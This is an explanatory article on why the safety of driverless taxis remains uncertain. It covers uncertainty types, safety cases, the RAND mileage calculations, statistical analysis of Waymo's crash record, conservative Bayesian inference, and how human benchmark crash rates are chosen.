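# Why confidence in the safety of self-driving vehicles remains limited

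## What it means to be uncertain about the safety of a self-driving vehicle

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that can complete all or part of a trip without a human driver. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. At Level 3, the system drives in some conditions, but a human must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system, such as the one in a driverless taxi, needs no human driver within stated conditions, because it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop if something goes wrong. A Level 5 system would do the same in all conditions.

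The stated conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, places, weather and other circumstances in which the developer designed the system to drive. A domain might consist of the surface streets of one city, by day and night, except in snow. A claim that a Level 4 vehicle is safe applies only within its domain. Regulators can also suddenly restrict where in that domain the vehicle may drive. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, from the state's freeways because its vehicles had repeatedly entered active construction zones, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets but continued its service on surface streets, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California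 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

A self-driving vehicle repeats one cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. Perception software turns the readings into objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds, planning software picks a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, describe a chain of "sense, understand, decide, act" and warn that uncertainty can build up along it. For example, the planning software cannot plan a path around a cyclist whom the perception software missed. Some companies do not divide the work this way. Tesla uses an "end-to-end" neural network trained on video of human driving, as The Straits Times noted in *China's Baidu launches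 AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*.

Waymo is the largest American operator. In June 2026 it had about 3,500 vehicles and was selling more than 500,000 rides a week (Axios, *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*, 2026). By the end of that month its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). In November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, though a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders (Teslarati, *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026). Amazon's Zoox serves the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas with a vehicle that has no steering wheel (Los Angeles Times, *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County*, 2026). The largest service in China is Baidu's Apollo Go.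 Baidu's chief executive said in a speech that it was present in 28 cities and had driven over 240 million kilometres fully driverless (IT之家, *百度李彦宏*, 2026). Its Chinese rivals include Pony.ai and WeRide.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Risk, in safety engineering, combines how often harm happens with how severe it is. One way to write it is R = Σ λₖsₖ, where λₖ is the number of events of severity class k per mile and sₖ is the weight an assessor gives that class. Two taxi services that each injure one person per million miles carry different risks if one injury in a thousand is fatal in one service and one in fifty in the other. Safety means the absence of *unreasonable* risk. According to the car industry's functional-safety standard, quoted in *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), how much risk is reasonable depends on "valid societal or moral concepts",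 so measurement alone cannot settle it.

Uncertainty about a self-driving vehicle's safety can be aleatory or epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains even when somebody knows the true rates. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more or better evidence could reduce it.

Suppose a good self-driving system has one fatal crash per billion miles on average, and a bad one has one per 100 million. If fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). Over 1 million miles, the good system has a 99.9% chance of having no fatal crash and the bad system has a 99.0% chance, so an assessor who sees a clean record learns almost nothing about which system is on the road. Over 1 billion miles, the chances are 37% and 0.0045%, so a clean record is about 8,000 times more likely from the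 good system than from the bad one.

If both fleets are in fact good and each drives another 100 million miles, each has a chance of just under 10% of at least one fatal crash. This is the aleatory part of the uncertainty. It is the same for both fleets, and further study of the crash rate won't reduce it, though a safer vehicle would have a lower rate and so a smaller chance of a fatal crash. The fleets differ in what an assessor can know about them. For the billion-mile fleet, the assessor can rule out a chance far above 10%. For the million-mile fleet, the chance might be 10%, or 63% if the system is the bad one. It might even be close to 100%, because a system that averages one fatal crash per 10 million miles still has about a 90% chance of driving its first million miles without one.

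All of this assumed a constant rate and similar miles. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses four levels of uncertainty, taken from the economist Sheila Dow, that show how much depends on such assumptions. Level 1 is randomness in the world. Level 2 is doubt about an estimated probability, which a confidence interval expresses. Level 3 is doubt about whether the evidence is complete enough to support a probability, and level 4 is doubt about whether we understand the structure that produces the outcomes. A billion incident-free miles narrow the interval at level 2. But if nearly all of those miles were on dry roads, the level 3 doubt about wet roads is as large as before. And if the developer replaced the software halfway through, it is not obvious what the average over the two versions describes.

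### How a complicated street becomes a doubtful argument

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) continue this line of work in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, where they look for the causes of uncertainty behind gaps in safety arguments for autonomous systems. Burton and Herd describe the underlying model in detail, starting with the vehicle's environment. City traffic is too varied and changeable to model completely. The vehicle observes it through noisy sensors with limited range and resolution. Its software interprets these imperfect observations using algorithms and learned models that are themselves simplifications. Engineers cannot always predict how these components will interact from the components alone.

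Two kinds of shortcoming result, which Burton and Herd name using terms from ISO 21448, a standard about hazards that arise without any component breaking. A *specification insufficiency* is a gap or mistake in the developer's definition of safe behaviour. A *performance insufficiency* is a failure of the system to meet that definition, for instance because a learned detector receives an image unlike any in its training data, or reacts differently to two nearly identical images.

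If a specification requires the vehicle to stop at a red light but doesn't mention police officers waving traffic through, a vehicle that sits at the light and blocks an ambulance has met its specification, and the specification is insufficient. If the specification does cover police officers but the perception software classifies this one as an ordinary pedestrian, the software's performance is insufficient. The two failures look identical to a bystander. They need different repairs, but it can be hard to tell from public information which one occurred. CBS News reported that Waymo's June 2026 recall covered nearly 3,900 vehicles whose software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, which sounds like a performance problem. Either kind of failure could explain why a Waymo vehicle tried in November to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing all the traffic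 behind them.

Both insufficiencies feed a third problem, assurance uncertainty, which is lack of confidence that the argument for a system's safety is complete and valid. Burton and Herd make this fairly precise. Let i be a situation, M the learned model, A the assumptions about the operational design domain, and G the guarantees that the model's output has to satisfy. Ideally G would hold in every situation that satisfies A. No realistic learned model manages that, so the requirement becomes a probability:

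P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

Here AC is the acceptance criterion, the success rate that counts as good enough. The situations have to occur in the same proportions as on the road, but nobody knows those proportions. Test engineers count the failures in a finite sample of situations. On this account, assurance uncertainty means not knowing how much the failure rate in the sample differs from the failure rate on the road.

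The failure rate measured in testing can differ greatly from the true rate even when every test is accurate. For example, a detector might miss half of all pedestrians on rainy nights and no one else. If a test set of 10,000 pedestrians contains ten rainy-night cases, the detector misses five people, a failure rate of 0.05%. If rainy-night cases make up one in a hundred of the pedestrians the vehicle meets on the road, the true rate is 0.5%, ten times higher. A test set of a million pedestrians with the same mix would make the confidence interval much narrower, but the estimate would still be 0.05%.

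Another gap arises because engineers often cannot measure G directly. "No collisions" is not a property of a detector, so they test a stand-in, such as locating hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres, and then have to argue that success on the stand-in is enough.

Nolte and colleagues replace "assurance uncertainty" with "risk" in Burton and Herd's diagram because the risk-management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This seems to lose the distinction between harm per mile and confidence in an estimate of harm per mile. A vehicle can be very safe even though the evidence for its safety is thin, or have a lethal flaw despite impressive safety documentation. A decision to deploy therefore needs to consider both quantities.

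### Safety cases, and why written requirements run out

The argument whose validity is in doubt is usually a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case is meant to provide assurance, which the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge definitions* describes as "justified confidence in a property". The main claim might be that a taxi is acceptably safe on the surface streets of Phoenix. Narrower claims support it, for example that the vehicle detects pedestrians reliably and that it brakes in time. Test results, analyses and driving records support these narrower claims.

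A safety case can fail in several places. The evidence may be bad, for example because someone mislabelled the test images. The case may make a false assumption about the context, such as that nobody rides a horse on the streets where the vehicle drives. Or the conclusion may not follow from the evidence. A vehicle with reliable detection and strong brakes may still not stop in time if the software between them is slow. Companies and regulators rely on safety cases when they decide about deployment, so these weaknesses can affect their decisions.

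The method works fairly well for conventional software because engineers can specify what the software has to do. For example, a brake controller must apply a given pressure within a given number of milliseconds. Engineers break that requirement into smaller ones, write code for each, and test the code against it. If the list of requirements is complete and the tests pass, the argument for safety is strong before the vehicle is ever driven.

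*The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of a person who sets out to drive from York to London. The goal is only partly defined, and the driver fills in the details on the way, such as when to let a bus out or what to do about a mattress in the road. An automated system has to make those decisions without a person's understanding. Engineers call the resulting gap between what people intend and what they manage to specify the *semantic gap*. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) adds that gaps in knowledge lead to incomplete requirements, which lead to incomplete testing because people don't write tests for requirements they haven't thought of.

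Replacing machine learning with hand-written rules would not remove the uncertainty that comes from the vehicle's environment. Nolte and colleagues quote the safety researcher Philip Koopman's slogan that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", the V-shaped diagram in which every requirement on one side has a matching test on the other. They reply that an open environment breaks it too. This seems right, because a team that wrote every driving rule by hand would still have to foresee situations such as a police officer at a red light. Learned software adds difficulties of its own, above all that engineers cannot tell how it will behave by inspecting its parameters. Nolte and colleagues hold that nothing can entirely remove the uncertainty that comes from the environment.

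They also describe the loss in Bayesian terms. Rigorous engineering used to provide a strong prior belief that a system was safe, which testing then confirmed or refuted. When the prior is weak, the case for safety has to rely much more on evidence from the road, and a million clean miles provide very little evidence, as the two fleets showed.

### Is a pedestrian's next step unknowable?

Chance is harder to distinguish from lack of knowledge on the street than it appears to be in crash counts. Whether a person standing at the kerb will step out in the next second seems a clear case of aleatory uncertainty, or chance, because people are free to step where they like.

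*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, describes uncertainty about the environment as aleatory when it reflects real variation in weather or traffic, and as epistemic when developers have modelled or tested those conditions badly. Uncertainty about whether a pedestrian will step into the road can be both. Suppose that of 1,000 people at the kerb, 20 step out. A prediction model that registers only their positions can at best give each person a 2% chance of doing so. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 are looking at their phones, and that 15 of the 20 who step out are in this group. A model that also registers where people are looking can give 15% to the phone users and about 0.6% to everyone else. Some of the first model's uncertainty was therefore due to missing information rather than chance.

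The better model still cannot predict which phone users will step off the curb. More cues, such as gait or a friend calling from across the road, might help. But some of these people may not have decided yet, in which case there is nothing to detect. A taxi service can operate without settling that question. In practice, uncertainty is aleatory *relative to* a given set of observations and a given model, and anyone who calls it aleatory should state both. A developer who attributes the 2% to "human unpredictability" has no reason to look for cues, such as phone use, that could improve the predictions.

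Whether the 15% holds in another city is a separate, epistemic uncertainty that observation there could settle. The problem is worse when the model has no percentage at all for the road user it encounters. If the model contains only people who walk, and the person at the kerb is on an electric unicycle, the software may produce a confident forecast for a pedestrian who does not exist. Burton and McDermid call this ontological uncertainty, complete ignorance within a model of something that matters, and they hold that the remedy has to come from outside the system. In the meantime, caution covers part of the problem, because a vehicle that slows enough to stop for anyone at the kerb does not need to know who will step out. However, a vehicle that drove this way throughout the city would be too slow to work as a taxi.

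Six sources of uncertainty prevent a confident judgment of the safety of driverless taxis from their present record. Fatal crashes are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles of driving give only a rough estimate of their rate. The human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers with which analysts compare an automated system, depends on which roads, drivers and crashes are included. Developers cannot list every dangerous situation in advance, and they have no direct way to count the ones they have missed. Learned components take their behaviour from training data, so inspecting them does not reveal how they will respond to a new input. Simulation produces miles far faster than road driving does, but those miles are useful only to the extent that the simulator resembles real roads. The software, the cities and the human supervision of the vehicles also keep changing, so a record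 from one combination may not hold for the next.

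## Estimating how often very rare crashes happen

The million-mile and billion-mile fleets were easy to reason about because the example specified their crash rates. For a real fleet, an assessor must estimate the rate from the miles driven and the number of crashes.

The same formula, e^(−λn), does this. It assumes that crashes follow a Poisson process, which means that they are independent and have a constant average rate. Now take a fleet that has driven n miles without a fatal crash, and ask how high λ could be before such a clean record would be surprising. The usual threshold for "surprising" is a chance of 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives λn = 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about

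3/n

If a fleet drives n miles without a particular kind of crash, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that the rate of such crashes is below 3/n per mile. Thirty million miles without one therefore support a claim that the rate is below one per 10 million miles, and no stronger claim. The 95% means that a fleet whose true rate was above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without such a crash. To say that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, an assessor must also have judged, before the driving started, how likely different rates were.

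### The RAND study and its 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is the best-known use of this arithmetic and the starting point for much of the later debate about test mileage. It uses the 2013 US road death rate as its human benchmark, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 32,719 deaths that year. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death (2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

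That is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. A Poisson count of x deaths has a standard deviation of about √x, so the 95% interval extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate in each direction. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Because the precision depends only on the number of deaths, measuring a safer fleet's death rate takes more miles.

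Their remaining question was how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is better than human drivers, if its true death rate is 20% lower. Write λₕ for the human rate and λₐ for the automated one. The difference between them has to be at least 1.645 standard errors, which gives

n = λₐ × (1.645 / (λₕ − λₐ))²

If the fleet's true death rate, λₐ, is 0.872 per 100 million miles, the required distance, n, is about 5 billion miles, over which the fleet would have about 43 deaths. It would still have only a 50% chance of passing the test, because its estimated death rate is as likely to be above the true rate as below it. An 80% chance of passing would require 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the vehicles were only 5% safer than human drivers.

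When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the Google project that became Waymo had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, so 275 million miles seemed an unrealistic target. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. At the pace El Español reported, about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million in the first half of July. Reaching 5 billion would take another 23 years at that pace, though the fleet is growing. The 275 million figure, the smallest of RAND's numbers, applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and people have died in crashes that involved Waymo vehicles.

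### Three crashes where human drivers would have had 58

Waymo publishes its crash rates and its driverless mileage, which it calls rider-only miles. The total consists of 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those that police recorded for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

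For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the rates are 0.01 per million miles for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo reports this as 95% fewer crashes, or 55 fewer, which implies 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. An exact Poisson interval gives the range of long-run averages that fit a small count. For a count of 3, the upper end is the average at which 3 or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the average at which 3 or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. The table gives intervals for the other outcomes, calculated the same way. Its figure for fatal crashes at the human rate uses 0.022 involvements per million miles, from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

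| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | At the human rate | Waymo vehicles | 95% interval for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 157 to 212 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| Death | about 6 | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |

If a fleet crashed as often as human drivers, the probability of its having three or fewer serious crashes would be about 2 in 10²¹, so chance does not explain the low count. The human crash rate used for comparison could be wrong, but it would have to be too high by a factor of more than six for the correct rate to fall within the interval for Waymo's.

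Three crashes are enough to distinguish Waymo's rate from the human rate, although RAND wanted 96 deaths to estimate a rate precisely. An estimate from three crashes is imprecise, and Waymo's true rate could be as low as a fifth of it or as high as almost three times it. But the human rate is about nineteen times the estimate, far outside that range. The human rate also adds almost no uncertainty to the comparison, since it is based on billions of miles.

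The evidence is less clear for individual cities. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, meaning none occurred. In Los Angeles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/67.1, or 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, it gives 3/8.6, or 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes on average over the Atlanta miles, and none about 15% of the time.

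Fatal crashes pose the Atlanta problem on a larger scale. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them, so it does not report them separately. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. (This rate is not directly comparable with RAND's, which counts people killed and covers all roads.) At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal involvements over the 50 million or so driverless miles Waymo had driven by the end of 2024. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would also have had none about one time in three.

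By June 2026 the human rate predicted about six.

### Who died, and who caused it

Federal reports contain no fatal crashes involving a vehicle with Level 4 automation between July 2021 and December 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. Three fatal crashes since then have involved a Waymo, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). In San Francisco in January 2025, a driver ran into the back of an empty Waymo stopped in traffic. The collision involved at least five other vehicles and killed one person. In Arizona later that year, a motorcyclist hit an empty Waymo from behind as it slowed to turn into a parking lot, and died after landing in the road. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* describes how the Waymo was hit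 in both crashes. The third death was in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The Dallas crash happened after the June cut-off and in a city whose miles are not in the 271.3 million, so the crash count for those miles is two. The exact interval for that count is 0.24 to 7.2 crashes, or 0.0009 to 0.027 per million miles, which includes the human rate of 0.022. A fleet no better than human drivers would have two or fewer fatal involvements over those miles about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Waymo is therefore right that the result is not significant, but only narrowly. One more crash over the same miles would raise the 6% to 15%.

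A non-significant result here is only weak evidence against the vehicles, because the test has little statistical power. If Waymo's true rate of fatal involvement were half the human rate, the record up to June 2026 would have had only a one-in-five chance of showing a statistically significant difference. To raise that chance to 80%, the fleet would need to reach about 900 million miles, which would take roughly three more years at 50 million miles a quarter. RAND's figure of 11 billion miles is far higher because it assumes a much smaller improvement over human drivers.

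The Waymo figures above count crashes in which a Waymo was involved, but many readers will care more about deaths that the vehicle caused. According to published accounts, there have been none, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/271.3, or 0.011 per million miles. This bound isn't directly comparable to the human rate of 0.022, which includes drivers who did nothing wrong. If we assume, for illustration, that human drivers were to blame in half of their involvements, the comparable human rate would also be 0.011, and the evidence would again be borderline.

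Establishing what caused a crash is also harder than it sounds. Most of Waymo's crashes do seem to be someone else's fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24, someone ran into it from a different direction.

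But the same review describes a crash in October 2025 that would not have happened without a Waymo. A routing error sent a car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got around it. A fifth, an SUV, hit a pickup truck while trying to pass, and the truck went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people had back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, and Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact, because police data on human drivers leave out such crashes too. This is statistically fair, but it means that Waymo's count of fatal crashes would still be two if the two people in the truck had died.

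Accounts of even a simple collision can differ. In Denver in August 2026, a driver pushed another car into the back of a stopped Waymo. Both drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason, while the company said it was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver at the back for following too closely. Counting all the crashes a vehicle was involved in is cruder than counting only those it was at fault for, but two people will usually get the same number.

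### From fewer serious injuries to fewer deaths

If Waymo vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, one could estimate that they also have about 95% fewer fatal ones, without waiting for another 600 million miles of driving. The rate of fatal crashes is the rate of serious crashes multiplied by the share of serious crashes that kill someone, so this estimate assumes that the share is the same for Waymo vehicles as for human drivers.

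The rate of serious crashes is in good order. The interval for it puts the reduction somewhere between 85% and 99%.

For human drivers, roughly one in ten serious-injury crashes is fatal (0.022 divided by 0.21), although the two rates come from different datasets. Waymo counts deaths in its serious-injury category, and both fatal crashes before the cut-off involved contact with a Waymo in traffic, so they should be two of its three serious crashes. If one in ten serious crashes were fatal, at least two of three would be fatal about 3% of the time. This is only weak evidence against the shortcut, because it rests on three crashes and a comparison made after the fact.

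There are decent reasons to expect a lower share. Waymo says that speeding, drunk driving, distraction and unbelted passengers contribute to most fatal crashes, and that its vehicles are designed to remove or reduce all of these. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and found that its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

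However, a car that never speeds can still be hit from behind by a speeding driver. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, but crashes in which one vehicle hits the back of another are only 48% below it, and secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision, are 59% below. If deaths come mainly from the kinds of crash that have fallen least, the average reduction overstates the reduction in deaths. Both of the deaths before the cut-off followed a collision with the back of a Waymo.

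Low speed limits and empty cars also complicate the comparison. Teoh and colleagues judged 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes up to 2024 to be serious enough that a reasonable person might have reported them to the police. Nearly half of these were on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The Waymo was empty in nearly half. Crashes at low speeds are less likely to be fatal, so the share of crashes that are fatal on slow streets may not hold on faster ones. An empty car has no occupants to injure, but people outside it are still at risk, and all three people who died were outside the Waymo.

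The shortcut also assumes that the software has no rare fault whose crashes are mostly fatal. If a fault caused one fatal crash every 100 million miles on average, the fleet would have had about a 7% chance of avoiding such a crash so far, so its record does not quite rule the fault out. The fault would raise the rate of serious crashes from 0.011 to 0.021 per million miles. Waymo could then still report 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, even though this fault alone would cause fatal crashes at almost half the human rate.

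The injury record is therefore a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it doesn't support a reliable estimate of how many fewer.

### Starting from what engineers already believe

The calculations so far have used only the vehicle's mileage and crashes, but every developer knows more about the vehicle than that. For example, it might have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop, which engineers can check by conventional methods. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines that kind of knowledge with road miles.

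In Bayesian statistics, an assessor states a prior, which gives a probability for every possible crash rate, and updates it with the evidence. But nobody can justify a probability for every rate, so people tend to pick a convenient curve. When deaths are very rare, the shape of that curve can determine the estimate. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the least favourable result.

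In the main example, the engineers aim for a death rate of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor is 90% confident (θ = 0.9) that the vehicle meets this goal. The assessor also accepts that no vehicle can do better than 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since tyres and engines can fail, and has no other prior information. The assessor then tests the claim that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, with a death rate no higher than p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

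Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all of its probability on just two rates. If nobody has died, the favourable 90% sits exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. The remaining 10% sits a hair above p. This is the most awkward place for it, because a vehicle that only just fails the claim is the hardest kind of failing vehicle to expose by driving. After n miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are at least

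(θ / (1 − θ)) × e^((p − ε)n)

With a prior of θ = 0.9, the odds before any driving are 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds must increase by a factor of 2.11, which takes 69 million miles. RAND's method requires 275 million miles. With a weak prior of θ = 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must increase by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The confidence that Waymo's mileage supports depends heavily on θ. If one counts only deaths that the vehicle caused and assumes there were none, an assessor who started with θ = 0.9 can have at least 99% confidence in the claim after 271.3 million miles, while one who started with θ = 0.1 reaches 67% from the same mileage. In a December 2025 mailing-list message headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the paper's co-authors wrote more generally that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe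 driving depends heavily on the confidence one could justify beforehand.

Deaths greatly increase the number of miles the conservative method requires. Zhao and colleagues take the 43 deaths in RAND's 5-billion-mile example and calculate how many miles would then support a rate 20% below the human one. Two standard Bayesian priors give about 6.4 billion. The conservative method gives 79 billion, and it needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods. This is because deaths change which prior is worst. The assessor said only that the rate was probably *below* ε, so the worst prior can put the whole 90% at 10⁻¹⁵, a rate at which even one death would be extremely unlikely. Every death is then very strong evidence for the bad rate. By the same formula, a company that reached 95% confidence after 69 million miles without a death, and then had one, would need about 1.5 billion more miles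 to regain that confidence.

Some penalty is reasonable, because a company that was sure its vehicle was a hundred times safer than a human driver should doubt that belief after a death, and not only blame bad luck. But the size of the penalty comes largely from the figure of 10⁻¹⁵, which seems hard for anyone to know well. Changing it to 10⁻¹¹ cuts the 79 billion miles to about 34 billion. The figure would be indefensible if "death" meant any fatal crash involving the vehicle, since no software can stop other people from driving into it. An assessor using the method therefore has to define failure before the first death, when there is less temptation to choose a convenient definition.

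### When one fault is in every vehicle

Both RAND's method and that of Zhao and colleagues assume that what happens in one mile is independent of what happens in another. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, but defend it as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. For human drivers it mostly is, because a drunk driver in Phoenix has no effect on how someone drives in Atlanta.

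Waymo's vehicles share software and support staff, so a weakness in either can show up in all of them. Since the start of the 2025–26 school year, the Austin school district has reported multiple cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing stopped school buses, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). In one case in January, the vehicle stopped and sent a query to a remote worker about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the vehicle drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the mistake is not unique to driverless vehicles.

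Suppose serious faults appear at random and each one kills m people across the fleet before the company stops it. For a given death rate λ, faults then appear at a rate of λ/m, so the chance of seeing no deaths in n miles rises from e^(−λn) to e^(−λn/m). The upper bound from the rule of three rises from 3/n to 3m/n. If each fault killed ten people, RAND's 275 million miles would become 2.75 billion. The bound on deaths that Waymo vehicles caused would rise from 0.011 to 0.11 per million miles, five times the human rate of fatal involvement.

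Ten deaths is probably too many, because a company would likely ground its fleet after one or two. It could then repair every vehicle at once, which is impossible with human drivers. Waymo's record pools miles from all its software versions, so it would not exactly describe the repaired fleet. Waymo's serious-injury result would hold even with considerable clustering. If serious crashes came in groups of five, human-level performance would mean about twelve groups. Waymo has had three serious crashes in all, and the chance of at most one group would be about 1 in 10,000. The fatal-crash count has no comparable margin for clustering.

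Mileage is also a poor measure of experience with hazards that affect a whole city at once, because the vehicles there encounter them together and their observations are not independent. Thousands of vehicles driving on the same dry evening encounter thousands of traffic situations but only one set of weather conditions. If a dangerous condition occurs in each city about once every five years, a company operating in five cities will encounter it about once a year, whether it has a hundred vehicles in each city or ten thousand.

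### What a decision can rest on

For a service that is already running, the choice is whether to continue. If Waymo's next 50 million miles resemble its last 271 million, and human drivers would otherwise drive them, Waymo's figures imply that continuing would avoid about ten crashes with a serious injury or a death. Human drivers would have 1.1 fatal involvements over that distance. Waymo would have 1.3 at the unfavourable end of its interval, so the worst case is about 0.2 additional fatal involvements. Continuing is therefore the better choice even if the true fatality rate is unknown.

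The same interval is much less reassuring for a large expansion. Over 10 billion miles, it ranges from about 9 to about 266 fatal involvements, compared with 220 for human drivers. Any promise about lives saved at that scale would depend on estimating deaths from injuries. A regulator can instead let the fleet grow in steps and check the number of fatal involvements before each one, although a fault shared by every vehicle could cause serious harm before the next check.

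Mileage is of almost no use to a company that is just starting. After 5 million miles without a fatal crash, it can rule out only rates of involvement in fatal crashes above 0.6 per million miles, 27 times the human rate. Permission to launch therefore has to rest on engineering evidence and on how strong a prior belief in the vehicle's safety that evidence can justify.

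## Choosing the human crash rate to compare with

Waymo's serious-injury result would hold even if the human crash rate used for comparison were six times too high. That margin is less generous than it sounds, because two careful sources give human injury-crash rates for San Francisco that differ by a factor of five. Waymo uses 6.71 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 in their July 2026 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund.

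Neither number is a mistake, because "safer than a human driver" has no definite meaning until someone decides which drivers, roads and crashes to count, and whose reports to rely on.

Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, give fifteen recommendations for making and judging such comparisons. They ask analysts to make the crash and mileage data for automated and human driving compatible before comparing them. If some bias remains, they advise testing how much it matters or choosing the option that makes the automated vehicle look worse. Seven of the fifteen authors worked for companies that develop self-driving vehicles, four of them at Waymo. However, two came from the Institute, and the advice to err against the automated vehicle does little to favour developers.

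### How 1,692 reports became 64 crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, has collected crash reports from self-driving companies since 2021 under a rule called the Standing General Order. A company must report a crash if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Until June 2025 the rule covered almost any contact; for example, one company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

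Police data on human drivers include only reported crashes, and police usually want a report only if the crash hurt someone or did more than a set amount of damage, typically $1,000. Many drivers do not report even these crashes. According to the federal estimate that Waymo cites, police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes and well over half of crashes that only damage property.

Teoh and colleagues therefore had to find the federal reports that resembled a police-reported crash. They started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on one crash, and removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped 239 of these because the incident happened off public roads, a human was driving, or there was no real crash (a parking-gate arm coming down on a car, for example). They also dropped two that had no usable description, which left 736.

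For each crash, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. The sensors stick out and break easily, so a light bump can do thousands of dollars of damage. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 "maybe" reportable, and counted both groups, which together are 22% of the 736.

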